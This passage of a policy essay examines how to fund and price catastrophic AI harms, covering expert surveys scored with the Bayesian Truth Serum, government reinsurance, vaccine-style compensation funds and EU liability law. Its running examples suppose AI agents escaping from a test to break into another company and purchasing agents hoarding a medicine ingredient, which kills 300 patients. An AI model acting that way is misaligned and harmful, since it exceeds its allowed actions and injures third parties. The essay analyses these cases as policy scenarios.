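log(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α · Σⱼ x̄ⱼ · log(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

The first part rewards surprisingly common answers. The second part penalizes inaccurate predictions. The penalty is zero for a perfect prediction, and the positive number α sets its weight.

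Suppose 100 experts say whether a developer's yearly chance of causing the $100 billion accident is closer to 1% or 0.5%. Forty choose 1% and 60 choose 0.5%, but everyone had predicted a split of 20 to 80. With natural logarithms and α set to 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Share who chose it | Predicted share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 20% | 0.69 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
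| 0.5% | 60% | 80% | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.39 |

The minority earns more, because twice as many people chose 1% as the group expected.

Respondents do best by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An engineer who has watched agents escape from a test will suspect that other engineers have seen the same thing. If she thinks the chance is 1%, she will expect more people to answer 1% than someone who has never seen an escape would predict, so 1% is the answer she expects to be surprisingly common. Prelec's proof requires many respondents and requires that the others also answer honestly. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

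A developer's answer could affect its fee as well as its score. If the state based its fee for the $40 billion layer on the average of the 100 answers, a developer that changed its own answer from 1% to 0.5% would save $2 million a year, so the reward for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout's alternative is to ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. He notes that rivals could still agree to understate everyone's risk, but that each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its competitors' fees. This incentive makes collusion harder, but it also gives every developer a reason to exaggerate how dangerous its competitors are, so the independent experts would have to outnumber the developers by a wide margin.

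### Pricing extinction

Trout's survey can at least cover extinction, which markets can't, because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Under the Bayesian Truth Serum, the survey's respondents are paid as soon as the answers are in.

But the scores depend only on what other respondents say. If all the experts share a blind spot, the method will reward them for honest but mistaken answers. This matters less for questions about everyday opinions, such as whether people like a product, because an honest answer to such a question is correct.

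Small disagreements among experts would also change the fee enormously, because extinction would do $80,000 trillion of harm at the $10 million per life used earlier.

| Yearly chance of extinction | Fair yearly fee |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion |
| 1 in a billion | $80 million |

No developer could pay the first fee. The second is more than Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of July, and OpenAI would hardly notice the third. Experts have no experience to help them choose between one in a million and one in a billion. The fee could therefore amount to a ban on frontier AI or barely affect it, depending on whom the agency invited to the survey.

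Trout acknowledges that governments are judgment-proof against extinction too. For that part of the risk, the programme would be purely a tax, since nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. It could still charge one developer ten times as much as another if experts agreed that the first was ten times as dangerous, even if both fees were far too low. Fees that companies can afford could therefore reward some precautions, but nobody could use them to judge whether the technology was worth the risk.

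The survey also has to list the disasters, because nobody can assign a probability to an event that isn't on the list. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Drug regulators rarely have this problem, because they know what liver damage looks like even when they don't know how often a new drug will cause it. Trout's survey would have missed the purchasing agents that hoarded a medicine ingredient in the earlier example, and the developer would have paid nothing for that risk.

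### Making insurers cost disaster scenarios

In August 2026, Carpenter and colleagues proposed that the American government copy a yearly exercise from its terrorism programme to have people imagine more disasters in detail.

The Treasury describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks each insurer to estimate its losses, including how much it would pay itself and how much the government would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses totalled more than $240 billion, over twice the programme's yearly limit.

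All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, when an estimate put the number of participants at more than 700. By comparison, 57 firms joined similar exercises at Lloyd's in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues think an AI version would help regulators find weak points and would calm some exaggerated fears, because underwriters would have to put figures on them.

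At that price the exercise is easy to recommend, but it would provide only part of what a risk-priced fee needs. It would give the government an estimate of a given disaster's cost, but not of its likelihood. *Dark Speculation* also has underwriters estimate the likelihood, and keeps them separate from the people who write the scenarios. Neither version shows which developer is more likely to cause the disaster. In the running example, insurers might correctly estimate the harm at $100 billion and still not know which developer had taken the $200 million precaution.

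The exercise would also have to be broader than the terrorism one. An insurer that has excluded AI from its policies can truthfully report that an AI disaster would cost it nothing, so the government would need an estimate of all the harm, including the uninsured part.

### Stetler's three tiers

Stetler would give the federal government a smaller role than Trout would. The government would reinsure the worst losses, those beyond what private insurance and an industry pool cover. Developers would have to meet safety standards to qualify, and officials could update the standards as the technology changed. Stetler prefers this to a licensing system in which regulators try to predict which models will be dangerous.

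If the law requires insurance and only developers with approved safety practices can get it, the approval works like a licence. This arrangement could still improve on ordinary licensing if insurers with money at stake had a say in the standards.

Stetler draws on nuclear power, terrorism, medical malpractice, crop insurance and flood reinsurance as precedents. They show that a government can keep insurance available when private insurers would leave the market, but several of them price risk poorly. The US government pays more than half of farmers' crop insurance premiums on average, so farmers pay far less than it costs to insure them. An AI fund on that model would pay victims reliably but give developers far too little reason to be careful.

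### What the industry has asked for

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she expected the federal government to provide a "backstop" for the company's spending on data centres, Gizmodo reported. The backstop would have protected lenders if OpenAI couldn't pay its debts, not victims of AI accidents. She withdrew the remark within days, writing that the word had "muddied the point", according to The National (2025).

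The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader prediction to the economist Tyler Cowen. He expected AI's economic impact to be so large that, he said, "I do think the government ends up as the insurer of last resort." According to Common Dreams, he compared this to past financial crises, so he too may have been thinking more of bankruptcies than injuries.

The White House rejected the idea. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there would be no federal bailout, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Unnamed officials said a financial backstop was "not on the table", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). In January 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Altman under what circumstances OpenAI would seek public money. She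 accused the company of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public pay for its failures (her office's *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026).

The requests in 2026 have been more about liability. In June, the insurance executive Mike McGavick said that insurers don't have the money to cover catastrophic cyberattacks without a government partner, Carrier Management (2026) reported. Hindustan Times reported that some people in the AI industry want a public backstop for liability itself, but it doesn't name them or say whether they offered to pay for it. An insurance fund differs from the subsidy that Warren objects to because the industry pays for it.

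### Subsidies and bailouts

A backstop is a subsidy whenever its price is below the expected loss. If the state charges $400 million a year for the $40 billion layer and the true chance of the accident is 2% a year, the expected loss is $800 million, and the state is giving the developer $400 million a year without a vote. The subsidy may go unnoticed, since even at 2% a single developer would average one accident every 50 years.

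Defenders reply that the state already provides a backstop and gets nothing for it. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a vital industry collapse, so developers can count on some help whatever the law says. An agreement made in advance lets the state ask for fees, security measures and openness in return. The state could also run classified tests that no private company could, such as tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, and share the results with insurers.

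This reply is a good one for helping victims, because if taxpayers would end up paying the last $40 billion anyway, collecting a fee for it can only improve matters. It is weaker for rescuing the developer. When the state compensates victims after the developer has gone bankrupt, the developer still loses its $20 billion and has that much reason to be careful. If the state also rescues the developer, the $20 billion is safe, and the precaution saves the developer nothing in that layer. A law creating a fund should therefore promise to pay victims and rule out payments to shareholders. Sacks' point that other companies would replace a failed developer makes such a rule more credible, at least while there are several developers.

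### Who would keep the fee honest?

Companies that pay a fee will lobby to lower it. Federal flood insurance in the United States shows how this can happen. In 2012, Congress voted to bring premiums closer to the true risk. Homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress reversed much of the change. In 2017, it cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt to the Treasury.

AI developers are far fewer than homeowners but much richer, and each would have hundreds of millions of dollars a year at stake. They could also argue that high fees would help foreign competitors. An administration could in turn use the fees to put pressure on developers, by raising the fee of one it disliked or offering to lower it in exchange for a favour. An October essay in Common Dreams warns that a government could use licences in a similar way, to get unrestricted military access to AI models.

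Trout's survey offers some protection because no official chooses the probabilities, although officials would choose the experts and the questions. Tying the public fee to a private price would be another safeguard. In the running example, the mutual and the state cover layers of the same size against the same accident. If the mutual halved its charge to a developer after an inspection, the state would have to halve its own. The mutual's members would lose their own money if they set the price too low, so they would have a reason to refuse a rival an undeserved discount. Accidents large enough to reach the state's layer would usually be rarer than those that reached the mutual's, so someone would still have to estimate the right ratio between the two prices. But a single ratio would apply to the whole industry, so it would be harder to set in one company's favour.

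Trout would also give the programme an expiry date, as the terrorism programme has. This forces Congress to review the terms and could shift more of the risk to private payers over time. It also gives lobbyists a regular opportunity to influence those terms. BOMA International (2026), which represents owners of commercial buildings, says that borrowers faced technical defaults on their loans after the terrorism programme lapsed for about two weeks around New Year 2015, and it now uses that episode to press for a long extension.

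### Or spend the money on regulation

The Common Dreams essay argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Nobody could pay for an existential catastrophe, so the essay calls for licences, independent tests before release and the power to stop a dangerous project. The argument is right about extinction but doesn't apply to a $100 billion power failure. The essay would still make insurance and compensation funds a condition of the licence.

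For harms that survivors can recover from, a fund and a regulator would compete more for engineers than for public money. Developers would pay the fund's fees, and taxpayers would pay only if the fees had been too low or an accident happened before enough had been collected. The fund would need engineers who can judge whether a developer's containment deserves a $200 million discount. The regulator would need the same engineers to write rules requiring such containment, and few of them work for governments.

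Trout expects his programme to produce better estimates of risk and safer designs, which would make good rules easier to write later. He doesn't claim that it would replace regulation. He also prefers insurance to newer market-based schemes because insurers are experienced and governments already know how to supervise them. This argument supports the private layers better than it supports a public layer that depends on an untested survey.

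When officials already know of a worthwhile precaution, they have little reason to wait for a fee to encourage it. They could require the $200 million precaution immediately and still charge for the 0.5% chance that remains. If the developer then found a way to halve that chance again, it would save $250 million a year across the three layers, an incentive it would not have under the requirement alone.

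## Funds that pay victims without holding anyone liable

Insurers, mutuals and public backstops pay only when somebody owes damages. In the earlier example, purchasing agents hoarded an ingredient of a common medicine and 300 patients died. A compensation fund would pay the families even if a court decided that nobody could have foreseen this, or if the families never learned whose agents did the hoarding.

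Four questions separate such a fund from an insurance fund.

| Question | Insurance fund | Compensation fund |
|---|---|---|
| Must victims find a liable party? | Yes | No |
| May they still sue? | Yes, and they may have to | Often only if they turn down the fund's money |
| Who contributes? | Those who create the risk, sometimes with the state | The same parties, or customers or taxpayers |
| Can the fund recover its payments from whoever caused the harm? | Rarely, because that party paid for the cover | Only if its rules allow it |

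European law requires every member state to have a body that pays the victims of hit-and-run drivers. The victim doesn't have to find the driver, and the money typically comes from motor insurers.

### How vaccine injury compensation works

The usual model for an AI compensation fund is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which the US Congress created in 1986 because it feared lawsuits against manufacturers would cause vaccine shortages. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), an injured person files a petition against the health secretary instead of suing the manufacturer, and a special master, who works much like a judge, decides it. A government table lists the injuries associated with each vaccine and how soon they appear. If the petitioner's injury matches the table, the special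 master presumes the vaccine caused it. Other petitioners have to show that the vaccine probably caused their injury, but no petitioner has to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

A tax on vaccines funds the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). The tax is $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The program pays for medical care and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the petition fails, as long as the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

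In return, victims give up part of their right to sue. They must apply to the fund first, and if they accept its award, they can't sue the manufacturer. Those who reject the award, or who withdraw after 240 days without a decision, can go to court, but the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects. The fund can take over a victim's claim against the manufacturer to recover what it paid, but it can recover little because the same bar applies.

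### The programme's record

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the federal agency that runs the programme, gives figures from 1988 to 1 August 2026.

| | |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed | 30,096 |
| Compensated | 13,310 |
| Dismissed | 13,360 |
| Still undecided | About 3,400 |
| Paid to petitioners | $5.0 billion |
| Paid to lawyers | $650 million |
| Average time to a decision | 2 to 3 years |

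Petitioners now succeed far more often than these totals suggest. The programme dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012, many of them claims that vaccines cause autism. Between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85% of decided petitions ended in compensation (Pearlman 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). According to HRSA, about 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury, so the fund probably pays many people who would have lost in court.

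The vaccine injury program has been much slower than Congress intended. The law calls for a decision within 240 days, but a 2014 government audit found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average, or about three and a half without the autism cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). Rizek says that today's two to three years is still quicker than other injury claims. The law allows only eight special masters, while the number of petitions per year rose by 62% in the decade to 2025. Lack of money doesn't explain the wait, because the fund held $4.7 billion in November 2025, enough for more than 20 years of payments at the current rate. An AI fund could have longer delays, since one faulty model might lead to thousands of claims in a week.

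The programme still involves lawyers, who received 31% of what the fund paid in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 9% ten years earlier. Some file petitions with the fund mainly so that their clients can later sue in court. One lawyer filed and then withdrew about 320 petitions so that clients could sue Merck over its Gardasil vaccine.

A no-fault fund can also be very hard to collect from. Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to a separate federal programme, which has a one-year deadline and doesn't pay for lawyers. By 1 June 2026, it had received 14,760 claims of all kinds, decided 8,004 and compensated 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

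Officials can change who gets paid by rewriting the injury table. In January 2021, the health secretary issued a rule removing shoulder injuries from the table, but the government later withdrew the rule. The Straits Times' *US Health Secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reported that the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, who has long attacked vaccines, launched a drive in October to record health problems after vaccination. The Congressional Research Service notes press speculation that he may add autism to the table, although research has found no link between vaccines and autism. A table of AI injuries would give future officials the same power over who gets paid.

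### Proposals for AI and self-driving cars

In *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, Olivia and Gábor Erdélyi propose "AI guarantee schemes", based on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. The schemes would pay victims when a lawsuit would fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or when suing would be too expensive or complex. AI companies would have to join and pay in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. Each industry would have its own scheme, run by the agency that already regulates it.

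It could be hard to decide which harms qualify. A victim who wants quick payment and a developer who wants to avoid a lawsuit both gain from calling the harm unforeseeable, so the scheme's administrators would have to check that claim independently. The proposal also treats a shock large enough to drain the fund as very unlikely, and therefore treats collecting more money after a disaster as largely unnecessary. A $100 billion accident would require far more money than such a scheme is likely to hold.

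Erdélyi and Erdélyi would also relax negligence law, which would send more victims to the fund. Under the Hand formula, named after an American judge, a defendant is careless if

P × L > B

where P is the chance of an accident, L is the harm and B is the cost of preventing it. They would change the right-hand side to B + U, where U is the value of AI to society. In the running example, the $200 million precaution prevents $500 million of expected harm, so skipping it is careless. If a court put U at $400 million, skipping it would no longer be careless. But society would keep that $400 million if the developer took the precaution, so U should count only when being careful makes the AI less useful.

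Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, considers regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new technology under official supervision and are temporarily exempt from some rules. A company can follow all the conditions and still hurt someone. Tran argues that when the company is primarily responsible, victims' payments are often late and too small, and proposes a state-backed no-fault scheme modelled on vaccine compensation. Public funding is easier to justify here than elsewhere because the state approved the test. Supervisors could also see whether a company had switched off its safeguards, which OpenAI's victims could not see.

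*Compensation at the Crossroads* (Pearl, 2018) proposes a fund for self-driving car crashes that would give courts time to work out who is liable when software drives. A tax on each fully autonomous car, split equally between buyer and seller, would cover injuries and deaths but not damaged property. Pearl roughly estimates that the fund would pay out $2 billion a year, which would require a tax of $270 per car if Americans bought 7.4 million such cars annually, or $800 if they bought 2.5 million. Manufacturers that joined would have to share data and take part in programmes to improve their designs.

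| | Who pays in | Who qualifies | What victims give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdélyi and Erdélyi | AI companies | Victims of unforeseeable harm, or of harm too costly to litigate | The right to sue, once they accept an award |
| Tran | The state stands behind the scheme | People harmed by tests that followed the rules | On the American vaccine model, the right to sue once they accept an award |
| Pearl | Buyers and sellers of self-driving cars | People injured by fully autonomous cars, and the families of those killed | The right to sue the car's manufacturer, designer or programmer, once they accept an award |

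### What victims gain

Supporters claim that these funds pay faster than courts, avoid arguments over proof and help victims who can't find a culprit. The vaccine record modestly supports the claim about speed. It also shows that even when nobody has to prove fault, somebody still has to decide what caused the injury. That is easier for vaccines because researchers can compare the health of millions of people who had the same injection. A table of AI injuries might cover routine accidents with delivery robots, but nobody could write an entry for a catastrophe that has never happened.

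The argument that funds help victims who can't find a culprit is more convincing. If a criminal attacks a hospital with an openly released model and disappears, a fund can pay the patients without knowing who the criminal was or which developer trained the model. Liability insurance can't do this, even with very high limits.

Pearl admits that a fund gives victims no public hearing and no power to demand the defendant's documents. That loss would matter for AI safety because if a fund had paid for the July breach and closed the case, nobody would have had to ask what warnings OpenAI had missed. A fund would therefore need its own investigators with access to developers' records.

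### What a flat levy does to care

A flat levy leaves a careless company no worse off than a careful one. Suppose a manufacturer with a fifth of the market for self-driving cars can fit a $50 sensor that halves the injuries its cars cause. Under Pearl's $270 tax, the sensor would save the fund $135 per car, well above its price. If the tax on every car fell to match the fund's lower costs, it would fall by only $27. The buyer would get half of that, so the manufacturer would recover only $13.50 of the $50 it spent on each car.

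Car manufacturers would still have a reason to fit the sensor because buyers care about their own safety, but an AI developer's escaped agents may harm only people who aren't its customers. In the running example, a developer that paid a flat levy for full cover would skip even the $50 million precaution, just as it would with full insurance if the insurer couldn't observe how careful it was.

The vaccine tax ignores differences between products too. Petitions filed from 2006 to 2024 led to about three awards per million doses of flu vaccine and about 0.4 per million doses of hepatitis A vaccine, yet both carry the same $0.75 tax. Some of the difference probably comes from badly placed injections, which manufacturers can't prevent. The flat tax also does less damage than it would in AI, because American regulators must approve every vaccine before it is sold, and frontier models need no such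 approval.

### Recovering the money from careless developers

A fund could pay victims and then recover the money from a careless developer. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that this makes no-fault schemes slower and more expensive, because someone has to investigate the cause. An investigation would add expense, but the delay needn't hurt victims if the fund pays them first. A fund with its own lawyers would also be more willing to sue than victims such as Hugging Face.

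Suppose a developer that takes a given precaution counts as careful and owes the fund nothing. The precaution then saves it money if

c < r · p · A

where c is the precaution's cost, r is the chance that the fund wins its claim after an accident, p is the yearly chance of an accident without the precaution, and A is the developer's assets. With a 1% chance of an accident and $20 billion in assets, the right-hand side is $200 million if the fund always wins. The $50 million precaution is worthwhile for the developer only if the fund wins more than one case in four. The $200 million precaution never saves it money, because the fund can't collect more than the developer has.

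Recovering the money from developers would also mean arguing about fault again, and it would work least well for the harms that Erdélyi and Erdélyi most want to cover. If nobody could have foreseen an accident, the fund will struggle to show that the developer was careless. Letting the fund recover without proving carelessness would solve this, but developers would then be strictly liable, as they would be without a fund under strict liability, except that victims would be paid faster.

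### Charging riskier developers more

Levies based on each developer's risk are the better solution, because a developer pays them before any accident and regardless of what a court would decide. Like insurance premiums, they work only if the fund can observe the developer's precautions.

The levy must also reflect the harm, which can be much larger than what the fund pays. The families of the 300 patients would receive $75 million at the vaccine programme's $250,000 per death, but the harm is $3 billion at the $10 million per life used earlier. A levy based on expected payments would charge the developer for only 2.5% of that harm, however well the fund judged the risk. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing contributions on what victims could win in court, which would probably be closer to the full harm. Victims of unforeseeable harm might win nothing, so the fund would have to base those contributions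 on what a successful lawsuit would bring. It could also charge less to developers who take precautions that help against many dangers, such as longer testing.

Recovery and risk-priced levies work best together. If the fund recovers the responsible developer's $20 billion under strict liability and raises the other $80 billion through risk-priced levies, the developer has as much reason to be careful as under a fully risk-priced insurance fund. Such a fund would need the same inspectors and liability rule as an insurance fund, but it could pay victims sooner and also pay those who never find out whose agents harmed them.

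## A European fund

EU institutions have discussed compulsory insurance and a fund for AI harms since 2017, but no EU law requires either. Kovac's fund, paid for jointly by industry and states, would need new legislation. Lawmakers could build on the earlier proposals, which include some of the details, and on the EU's existing fund for failing banks, which charges riskier banks more.

### Compulsory insurance for robots

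In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose rules on liability for robots and AI. It wanted producers to insure their robots, as motorists insure their cars, and it wanted a fund to pay for damage that no policy covered. Unlike motor insurance, which covers human mistakes, robot insurance would have to account for everyone who might be responsible, from the programmer to the owner.

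Parliament left the fund's design open and listed options to study. The EU could have one fund for all autonomous robots or a separate one for each category. Contributors could pay once, when a robot went on sale, or regularly during its life. Each robot would have a registration number, so anyone dealing with it could look up the fund and its contributors.

A single payment would work poorly for AI models because a developer that had already paid would save nothing by making its model safer later. The registration number might help someone hit by a delivery robot, but a victim of escaped AI agents would be unlikely to know which number to look up.

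Another option would have let manufacturers, programmers, owners and users limit their liability by contributing to a fund. The developer in the running example would skip even the $50 million precaution if a flat contribution removed most of its liability. Parliament also insisted that, except in cases of property damage, victims should not receive less compensation just because a machine had harmed them, so the limit would probably have applied only to property damage.

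### The expert group's report

The European Commission set up the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) recommended strict liability for operators of technology that may cause significant harm in public places. The report distinguished the frontend operator, which decides how to use the technology, from the backend operator, which keeps defining its features and supporting it. Whichever has more control over the risk would be strictly liable. If a hospital uses an AI agent that runs on the developer's servers, the developer may well have more control.

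The group was cautious about compulsory insurance. It thought insurance most suitable where harm could be frequent or severe and the operator probably couldn't pay. Faure and Li later proposed a similar test. The group warned that if no insurer would sell the cover, a duty to insure would keep the technology off the market. Capping liability or accepting other proof that the operator could pay might help.

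It saw no need for new compensation funds if the liability rules worked properly, with two exceptions. Wherever insurance was compulsory, a fund should pay for damage by uninsured or unidentified technology, as motor funds do after hit-and-run accidents. States might also compensate people seriously injured by cybercrime in the same way as victims of violent crime. It discussed catastrophes only in a footnote, which is the closest any of these EU proposals came to Kovac's fund. There it noted that insurers may be unable to cover catastrophes fully and that a public-private partnership like the one for American nuclear plants may be required.

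### Strict liability with a €2 million cap

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) included the full text of a proposed law. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Under the proposed law, operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. They couldn't escape liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. The Commission would keep a list of high-risk systems and review it at least every six months.

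The law would also have capped what an operator owed at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage and some other economic losses. If one operation of a system harmed several people, they would have had to share those sums. If a court treated the medicine shortage that killed 300 patients as one operation, each family would have received at most about €6,700.

Such a cap would have given operators almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe. An operator with a 1% yearly chance of an accident would expect to pay at most €30,000 a year, and halving that chance would save it at most €15,000. Victims could often still have sued the producer under product liability law. But Parliament wanted its own rules to take priority when the producer was also the only operator, so a developer running its own agents might have owed no more than €3 million after a $100 billion accident.

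Parliament rejected a publicly financed compensation mechanism at EU level as "not the right way to fill potential insurance gaps". It preferred that the Commission work with insurers on better data and affordable policies. It encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds for exceptional disasters in which the damage far exceeded the caps. It suggested the same for harm caused by dangerous systems that the Commission had not yet put on its list.

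A temporary national fund could help the families of the 300 patients. But a fund created after the accident couldn't have charged the developer beforehand, so it would have given the developer no reason to be careful.

### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was much more modest. It kept the rule that victims must show that somebody was at fault but made this easier in two ways, according to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*. National courts could order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output unless the company showed otherwise.

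These rules would have helped more victims win claims, which would have strengthened the incentives of developers that expected to escape liability, but they would not have solved the problem of developers that couldn't pay. The Commission left strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the deadline for national laws, which would have been about 2030 at the earliest.

That review will never happen, because the Commission has withdrawn the proposal. It announced in February 2025 that it would probably do so because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal was already in trouble. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. EAPIL's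 *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reported that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October.

IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, justified the withdrawal by arguing that the directive would have led to different rules in different member states. The criticism is fair, because each state turns a directive into its own law, but withdrawing this one left the existing national differences in place. Parliament had asked in 2020 for a regulation, which would have avoided the problem by applying directly in every member state.

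The Commission said in February 2025 that it would assess its future approach to AI liability, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025). In April 2026, Parliament's history of the proposal still ended with its withdrawal, and there seems to be no replacement.

### What the new product liability law covers

The EU did adopt the other half of the Commission's 2022 package, a revised Product Liability Directive, in October 2024, as Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* notes. It will apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update.

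People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. The old law let states cap a manufacturer's total liability, but the directive removes that option. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim against its importer or its representative in the EU.

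The directive has large gaps when applied to the accidents discussed so far.

| Accident | Likely result under the revised directive |
|---|---|
| Agents escape from a test and break into another company | No claim, because only people can claim and the agents were never on the market |
| Purchasing agents cause a medicine shortage and 300 patients die | Uncertain, because the developer can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
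| An AI system causes a long power cut | Households can claim for damaged belongings, but factories can't claim for lost production |
| A criminal removes the safeguards from an openly released model | Probably no claim against the original developer if the harm came from the criminal's changes |

The defence in the second row matters most for Kovac's argument because it excuses manufacturers from liability for the harms he worries about. The expert group wanted to abolish it for emerging technology. The directive keeps it but lets member states remove it in some circumstances.

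The directive doesn't require manufacturers to carry insurance. If nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, member states may use national compensation schemes, preferably without public money. A state could rely on this provision to set up its own AI fund, but the directive doesn't create one.

### Insurers against compulsory insurance

Insurance Europe, the federation of European insurers' associations, opposed compulsory AI insurance in its response to the AI Liability Directive. It argued that such insurance works only when risks are similar and there is enough data, competition and reinsurance. AI ranges from medical software to delivery robots, so a single requirement would suit few of its uses. The federation also expected compulsory insurance to raise premiums and make customers less careful, and wanted insurers to remain free to decide what they cover. It had raised similar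 concerns about robots in 2017, according to EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017).

Insurers would normally welcome a law that forces people to buy their product, so their opposition is some evidence that they don't know how to price it. But they also have a commercial interest in choosing their customers, and a compulsory scheme would restrict that choice.

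Their objection is strongest against the 2020 resolution, which would have covered operators in many industries. Insurance Europe pointed out that no register of these operators exists, whereas cars are registered. A fund for a few frontier developers would avoid that problem, and the risks it covered would be more alike. But it would have even less data, so a European fund would have to set its first contributions by inspecting developers and asking experts.

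### Strict liability for general-purpose AI

A fund that covers only damages for which someone is legally liable would also need a broader liability rule than the new directive provides. Fernandez (2023) argued for one on behalf of the Future of Life Institute in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*. Under this proposal, developers of general-purpose systems, which can perform many different tasks, would be strictly liable.

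Fernandez argued that a victim can't be expected to explain how such a system works when machine learning experts struggle to. Judges would also have to decide how much care was enough, although the industry had no accepted standards. Developers' contracts often disclaim liability and leave smaller companies that build on their models with duties they can't fulfil.

The revised Product Liability Directive now addresses part of this argument. A victim no longer has to show that a software maker was careless, and the presumptions make a claim easier to prove. But liability still requires a defect, and the directive that Fernandez wanted to amend no longer exists.

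Her threshold is out of date. She proposed applying strict liability to models trained with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the institute's 2026 model bill for American states. A European fund for catastrophes would have little need for contributions from every company with a model above her threshold.

### A legal basis

Parliament based both of its requests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the single market. A law under this article needs the approval of Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, so no single government can block it. But the article excludes taxes, which generally require unanimity.

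A contribution that pays for cover is easier to defend under Article 114 than a charge for a risk that nobody could ever be compensated for, such as extinction. But governments can be cautious even about ordinary contributions. The EU created the Single Resolution Fund, which helps wind down failing banks, with a regulation under Article 114, yet in 2014 governments signed a separate agreement on transferring and pooling the banks' money. They would probably want a similar agreement for an AI fund.

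### Who would pay in

The EU already has a way to identify the likely contributors. Under the AI Act, its main safety law for AI, developers must notify the Commission of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before they offer such a model there. Parliament suggested a similar requirement for liability claims in 2020.

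An EU fund could therefore charge American and Chinese developers as a condition of selling in Europe. The charge should cover the developer's whole operation, including internal tests, because agents can escape from a laboratory in California and damage a hospital in Lyon. A charge only for models on the European market would miss accidents like the one in July.

### Charging banks by risk

The Single Resolution Fund sets each bank's contribution according to its size and its risk. In simplified form, bank i pays

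T × (Bᵢ × Rᵢ) / Σⱼ (Bⱼ × Rⱼ)

where T is the total the fund wants to collect that year, B is the bank's size (its liabilities minus its own capital and its guaranteed deposits) and R is a risk multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. Half of the multiplier depends on the bank's risk exposure, such as how little capital it holds. The rest depends on its funding, its importance to the financial system and other indicators that the authorities choose. The smallest banks pay a fixed sum.

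Suppose an AI fund covered the five equal-sized developers from the earlier pool for the $80 billion of harm beyond each one's own assets. It would need $800 million a year from each, or $4 billion in total. The next table applies the bank formula, with a multiplier of 1.5 for developers that don't take the $200 million precaution and 0.8 for those that do.

| | A developer with the precaution pays | A developer without it pays | Fair price with the precaution |
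|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | – | $800 million | – |
| One developer takes it | $471 million | $882 million | $400 million |
| All five take it | $800 million | – | $400 million |

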